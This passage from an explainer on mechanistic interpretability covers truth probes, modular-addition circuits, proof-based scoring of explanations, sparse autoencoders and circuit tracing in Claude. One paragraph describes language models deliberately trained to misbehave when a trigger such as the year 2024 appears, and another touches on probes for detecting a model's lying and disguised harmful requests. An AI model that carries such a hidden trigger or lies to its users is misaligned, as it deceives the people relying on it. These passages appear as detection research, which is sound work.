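Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output after a property is removed doesn't prove that the network ignores that property, because it may use another copy of the information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) checks for such copies of the Othello board. Removing the probe directions for a square reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, even with a newly trained probe. One round of removal was enough, whereas removing part of speech from BERT took 22. The OthelloGPT result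 rules out a second linear copy at the layer tested, but not a copy in some other form.

### When probes fail on new data

Many recent probes are built to detect whether a statement is true or whether a language model is lying. They often work very well on data like their training data and fail elsewhere. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 AUROC when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but missed sycophantic lying. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

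*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares the directions that probes learn for different tasks. Most pairs of directions were more than 60 degrees apart (a cosine below 0.5), and probes transferred between tasks only when their directions were closely aligned. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal direction for truth. But the later study found that a probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so a shared direction can exist even if a probe trained on one dataset learns a different direction.

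*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that a probe may fail to transfer to new data because it learned correlations peculiar to its dataset, and not because the model lacks the relevant representation. In Garg's recheck of published truth probes, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was 7% accurate on statements that one number is smaller, when applied to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Any pair of numbers that makes "x is larger than y" true makes "x is smaller than y" false, so a probe that learned whether the first number was larger would get nearly everything wrong. Training on both kinds of statement removed this shortcut, and the resulting probe was 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier using only the wording was at chance.

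Less dramatic changes in the data can also make probes unreliable. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that rewording and typing errors can disrupt truth probes, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have difficulty with long texts and multi-turn conversations. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes for a model's confidence transfer reasonably well to new questions in the same domain, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency fail on essays from collections they weren't trained on.

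A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe detects. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model answers, whether it will succeed. With long reasoning, a linear probe scored 0.64 AUROC on one test and a nonlinear probe scored 0.76, which suggests that some of the signal remained but had changed into a form that a weighted sum could no longer capture.

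A probe's score may also be lower on new data because the data contain less information to recover. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task where the best possible probe score can be calculated. On noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

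Probes can still be useful as detectors, because detecting a behaviour doesn't require knowing how the network produces it. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as the year 2024. The researchers computed a direction from the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to simple questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the direction detected triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%.

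### Probes find only what someone looks for

Every probe needs labels, so someone has to think of the concept first. Li and colleagues labelled the Othello board by colour, a sensible choice, but their linear probes failed because those labels didn't match the simple linear code the network used. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

Even when researchers correctly guess what a network represents, their probes can miss structure in how it does so. The "mine" and "yours" probes consist of 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, suspected that these directions had common parts. They trained a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each state, and combines them. It reached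 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and interventions based on it also changed the predicted moves as expected. They could recover the original linear directions from it almost exactly. Earlier work had missed this organization because its probes treated every square separately.

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of, so probes can't show what else a network represents, or how much. Telling a square's three states apart takes two directions, so the board's 64 squares account for at most 128 of the 512 dimensions in the Othello network's activations. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, but only because they thought to train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are meant to find a network's features without starting from a list of labels.

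## Has any trained network been fully explained?

For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the algorithm that training produced, written it as a formula and checked the formula against the weights. It is harder to say whether any of these networks has been fully explained, because people have very different standards for a full explanation.

A full explanation should at least be faithful, complete and predictive. It is faithful if the network performs the steps the explanation describes, so that altering one of them inside the network changes the output as expected. It is complete if it covers everything that affects the output, including the causes of the network's mistakes. It is predictive if it gives the network's output for inputs that nobody has tried. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly call for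 explanations that capture a trained network's whole functional structure and let people anticipate its responses to new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that an explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong.

### Adding on a circle

The best-known case is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It has about 227,000 parameters, calculated from its published dimensions.

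People do the same kind of addition, modulo 12, when they work out that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour on a clock is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2 o'clock.

The network puts 113 numbers around a circle instead of 12. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, and gives every possible answer c a score:

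cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
score for c = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. The right answer scores 1 and all others score lower. For 9 + 5 on the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

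With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles and adds up the scores. Each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. Answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

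Nanda and colleagues found signs of this algorithm throughout the network. The input weights noticeably used only six of the 56 possible step sizes (or frequencies), and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the cosines and sines of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

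They also changed the network to see whether it relied on these parts. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency fitted the activations well. Replacing those activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3%. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores lowered the loss by 70%.

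This is very good evidence that the explanation is faithful, and the formula predicts the answer for every pair of inputs. But the explanation is incomplete, because the remaining 79 neurons didn't fit well. The formula also does better than the network, so the formula must leave out something that makes the network slightly worse. The network made almost no mistakes, so there was little chance to test whether the explanation could predict them.

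Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues detect progress during training that accuracy alone didn't show. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. By testing earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies, they found that the circle algorithm had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. They could identify those frequencies only from the finished network, though, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

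A network built from an explanation can also be more accurate than the network being explained. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that were trained on modular addition with many wrong labels and got only 0.40% of answers right. Their weights still contained traces of the waves, and idealized networks built from those traces were 95.8% accurate. A hand-built network that works well may therefore show what the trained network nearly learned, so researchers still have to compare the two directly.

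### Clocks and pizzas

A similar network may use a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer added angles as described above. Another, whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally, used a method they call the pizza.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to the 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is the 1 itself. Both pairs add up to 2, and since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and each other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on or, allowing for noise, which slice of the pizza.

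This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The score has an extra factor that shrinks to zero for such pairs:

score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others.

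When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and some used both at once. But most of the networks they trained used neither in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged their inputs in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have been close. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these.

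Even the pizza algorithm needs more explanation than its formula, because no single neuron computes it. He, Wang and colleagues studied how neurons combine in two-layer networks without attention (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026). Each neuron's weights follow a wave with a single frequency, and its output is a poor guide to the answer. But the waves' starting points are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs, as in a majority vote. They proved this for a simplified network that squares its activations instead of using ReLU. Some error remains. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, their formulas give the highest score to 8, but about half that score to 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5.

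McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to every active neuron's group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers. They also correctly predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus.

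Both descriptions can be correct. The general one applies to far more networks, but it leaves out that a pizza network has trouble with opposite inputs, which someone would need to know to predict its mistakes.

### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Researchers have published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network trained on a related task. The network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. The rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, form what mathematicians call a group.

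Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that networks trained to combine rearrangements of objects turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later argued that the neurons instead detect whether a rearrangement belongs to a particular set, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Both groups supported their explanations with evidence from the networks' weights.

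Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier explanations were right about single neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, the network stores five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects makes the points swap places. A full circuit has neurons for all 25 pairings of these points. The neurons' outputs add up to a pattern of scores that has the same shape for every input, but its peak moves to the right answer.

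To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof that the network is accurate. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the idealized network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
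4. Count the inputs for which the lead is bigger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose the right answer leads by 8 points in the idealized network. If the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is certain to be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 10, the real network may still be right on that input, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

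Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would also prove its accuracy, without any explanation, so a good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time. In Wu's explanation, every input produces the same pattern, so checking the idealized network on one pair is enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation that fits the network badly gives a weak guarantee, and one that is no simpler than the network saves no time.

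Wu and colleagues scored explanations of 100 trained networks by how much accuracy they could prove from each explanation. With Stander's explanation, they could not prove accuracy above 0% for any network. With their own, they proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. For most of the others, they could prove nothing. When they looked into these failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, although it had looked convincing from the weights. Some networks, for example, lacked neurons for some of the pairings.

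A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% isn't strong evidence against one, since someone might find a less wasteful way to turn the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues say this about their own treatment of Stander's explanation. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew didn't work as Stander described, and the results still seemed to support Stander's explanation. An intervention can therefore seem to support a wrong explanation if rival explanations predict the same effect.

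### More than one explanation

Even when an explanation is faithful, others may fit the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small XOR network, then repeated the search in networks of different sizes trained on various logic gates. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

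They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search every circuit in it, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

Part of the problem is what they counted as an explanation. They accepted a circuit if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, even if the intact network also used the removed parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This would disqualify many of the circuits but might still leave more than one, and they note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe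 different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

This problem is less likely to affect the modular addition work than the XOR circuits, because the modular addition explanation accounts for most of the network's neurons and for the strength of its scores, while the XOR circuits only had to produce the right answers. Still, nobody has checked every alternative, and a proof of accuracy doesn't rule out a different explanation that would give an equally good proof.

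### A stricter test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, defines full understanding much more strictly. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC's test is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. One family of networks takes a list of numbers, one at a time, and identifies which was the second largest. The smallest network in the family takes two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC worked out from the weights that this network should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

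ARC judges whether such an explanation is full by adding up its surprise in bits. Each yes-or-no fact that the explanation relies on, such as whether a weight is positive, adds one bit. Anything about the network's accuracy that remains surprising adds more. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network. This rule stops people from passing off a long list of separate cases as an explanation. The explanation of the ten-parameter network came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the training involved.

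ARC has only partly explained a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. Five of its 16 neurons track values such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent number is left out. Extending this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network, and they couldn't use what they had learned about the trained network to estimate its accuracy well.

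The modular addition network is about 500 times larger than the 432-parameter network, but people understand it much better by ordinary standards. Its task has a regular structure, so one formula describes hundreds of neurons. ARC has published no such formula for the smaller network. But by ARC's standard, the modular addition work isn't obviously complete either, because its approximations leave errors that nobody has fully accounted for.

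### Why the method has not simply scaled

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to small networks on one task. They also had a complete mathematical description of addition to work from. No one has such a description of everything a language model learns to do, so researchers have to discover the task and the algorithm at the same time. Researchers have traced circuits for particular behaviours in large language models, but not for a whole model.

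Approximation errors also accumulate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced proof-based scoring in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They identified small errors with no pattern as the main obstacle. A proof has to assume that such errors add up in the worst possible way, which can quickly make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Checking cases one by one doesn't scale, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation. ARC could check them all for a network that reads two numbers but not for one that reads ten.

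Some networks may have no explanation short enough for people to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. The explanations of small networks are encouraging, but researchers chose many of the tasks those networks were trained on because the tasks have neat solutions.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a different kind of explanation. They argue that the main obstacle to a theory is how complex networks are, not that their workings are hidden, since researchers can measure every weight and already know the rule that changes it. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, simple laws that relate a network's size to its performance, and patterns that appear in many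 different networks. They expect these to develop into a "learning mechanics", which would relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology.

This theory would mostly describe averages, just as the physics of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. It might predict how well a network will perform or what kind of representations it will form, but not what a particular neuron represents. Simon and colleagues still hope it will give interpretability research a firmer basis.

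Modular addition already has a small theory of this kind. A study by He and colleagues showed that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment wins. In their simplified setting, the random starting weights therefore determine which frequency a neuron ends up with. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that this analysis can't explain why training produces waves, because it begins by splitting the weights into waves. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the training data.

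## Can the features of a large model be separated and named?

Researchers have no known formula to look for in a language model, so an obvious way to start is to examine the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they collect the passages of text that make it most active and look for something the passages share, but often there is nothing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurons of language models as typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A researcher who knows only that such a neuron is active can't tell which of those things the model has detected.

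### Three features in two numbers

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. (Some researchers disputed this in 2026, as the next section describes.)

The smallest useful example stores three features in two numbers. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two:

A = (1, 0)
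B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network stores the sum of their directions. To read a feature back, a later step multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0, because each direction overlaps the others by −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative readings to 0.

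| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active. With two active, both readings fall by half, and with three, the features cancel out and all the readings are zero. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 99% of the cases with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 43% do.

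The example also produces polysemantic units. The first stored number changes when any of the three features is active, and the second changes when B or C is active. Someone who studied either number alone would see it change with unrelated features, although each feature has a definite direction.

Negative overlaps are easy to deal with because the ReLU removes them. Positive ones are more harmful, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) points out, because they make a feature seem present when it isn't. With five features in the plane, 72° apart, an active feature gives each of its neighbours a reading of 0.31. The standard formula, given in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), has an extra term that can fix this:

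readings = ReLU(WᵀW·f + b)

Here f lists how active each feature is, W holds the directions, and b is a list of constants. Setting each constant to −0.31 reduces the false readings to zero but also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

Small networks do learn to store features this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained networks to compress 20 features into five hidden numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, eventually fitting all 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, since errors in those features increase the training loss more.

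A language model represents text in a space with thousands of dimensions, compared with a plane's two. Such a space has vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. Superposition would therefore suit a language model well, but that doesn't prove that language models use it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, it may be possible to recover them from the activations alone, with no labels. The most common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used:

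1. **Collect activations.** Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the list of activations, x, at one layer for every token.
2. **Encode.** Calculate how active each feature i is: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ). The direction eᵢ and the constant bᵢ are learned.
3. **Decode.** Rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … The directions d and the constants c are also learned.
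4. **Calculate the loss.** Add the squared error to a penalty for using features: loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). Training adjusts the autoencoder to lower this loss and leaves the language model as it was.

The penalty makes the solution sparse. In the plane, the stored numbers (1, 0) could mean that A is active at strength 1, or that A is active at strength 2 and B and C are each active at strength 1, since 2A + B + C gives the same point. Both descriptions rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty multiplies each activity by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using tiny activities and very long directions.

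The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the autoencoder underestimates the strength of every active feature. If A's true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features for each token.

An autoencoder's features come without names. To name one, researchers look at the passages that activate it most, or they have a language model write a description and test whether that description predicts the feature's activity on other passages. Researchers call these units "features", but a given unit may not correspond to anything the model being studied represents.

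### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Earlier work had mostly used much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would work at that scale. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token.

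One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The inputs that activated it most strongly were almost all references to the bridge, including some in Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

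Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Lowering it made the model predict the result a faulty program would have given without the fault. A third feature responded to functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced it on for a function that multiplies, the model predicted that the function would return 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, instead of 2.

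Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the features just duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In random samples, the features were also easier to interpret than the neurons, by both manual and automated scoring.

The experiments that changed features are much better evidence than the lists of matching passages, because the researchers named the features from the text that activated them, then changed them in other text and got effects that fit the names. However, they chose their main examples for being easy to interpret.

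The method also avoids one limitation of probes, because it needs no labels. The paper points out that an autoencoder wouldn't have assumed that the Othello network sorts discs into black and white. But it might not have found the right answer either. The paper cites a report by Robert Aizi, whose autoencoders recovered only nine of 180 features of the Othello board.

### What the autoencoders left out

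Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest had only about 12 million, because 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They thought their list of features was probably "orders of magnitude short", and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

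Several broad features can together identify something specific, so a missing feature doesn't always mean missing information. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But the autoencoders also failed to reproduce some of the activations, leaving up to 35% of the variation unexplained.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remainder in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Some of it shrank as the autoencoders grew, but in the middle layers part of it stayed about the same size. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. This suggests that the remainder isn't made up only of rare features the autoencoder hadn't learned yet, since a bigger autoencoder should gradually remove those.

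No weighted sum of the original activations could predict that part of the error. New autoencoders that Engels and colleagues trained on it were less accurate and harder to interpret than those trained on the predictable part. The unpredictable part also affected the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. The researchers expect it to persist in still larger autoencoders, extrapolating from autoencoders of very different sizes.

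Gao and colleagues measured how much GPT-4's predictions depend on the part of its activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, then replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

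The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer ruins a language model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with training compute is more informative because it shows how much of the model's ability depends on what the autoencoder misses.

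### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and applied sparse autoencoders to the resulting untrained networks. A language model then wrote a description of each autoencoder feature and tried to use it to tell which words in a passage had activated the feature.

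In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. It was possible to fail the test, since the scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

A plausible reason is that text is already made of rare, meaningful parts. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "rain". The label would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

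The trained networks' features did differ in one way, responding to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to several kinds of code errors in several programming languages is much harder to explain away than one that responds to a single word.

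In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some used much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

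They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping the features' directions near their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

This result is less damaging than it first seems, because the directions were only partly random: each could move up to 37° from where it started. In one of the models, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given useful one. Moving it 37° towards the useful direction gives a cosine of about 0.6 between them, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6.

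Still, some completely fixed autoencoders matched normal ones at picking out a single feature for a concept such as the topic of a news story. Among tens of thousands of random directions, one is likely to fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say their results cast doubt on the current tests but do not rule out autoencoders in general.

### Weak results on practical tasks

If autoencoders find the concepts that a model actually uses, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on an attempt to use them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests were disguised with tricks that were absent from the detector's training data. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle these better than an ordinary linear probe, which uses thousands of numbers and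 can pick up accidental patterns in them.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder must have lost some relevant information.

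The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of these results and partly because other groups had found similar problems. One such paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), also found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at spotting faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues had found autoencoders useful only for that task, in which the features revealed that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

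These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had thousands of labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), argue that autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. This difference would explain most of the conflicting results. It is also why biologists have tried autoencoders on protein models, which a later section covers. But a discovery made this way needs a separate check, because the autoencoder's output doesn't show whether a new feature is real.

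### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features at one layer doesn't show how the model computes the features at the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps, called attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains the method. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which a large set of features stands in for the neuron layers. These features have to reproduce the neuron layers' outputs, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own inputs. For each prompt, the replacement model uses the original's attention patterns and adds correction terms wherever its results differ from the original's. The graph then shows which features increased or decreased which others on the way to the answer. The researchers remove minor connections and manually group features with related meanings.

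Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that favoured naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph showed a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

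These findings described the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

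This is strong evidence that the Texas features do what their name suggests, because the researchers chose the names and groups before making the changes, and a random disturbance would rarely produce the capital of the right state. It also shows that some parts of a large network have known roles. *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar steps in another company's model, Llama 3.1, so they aren't unique to Claude.

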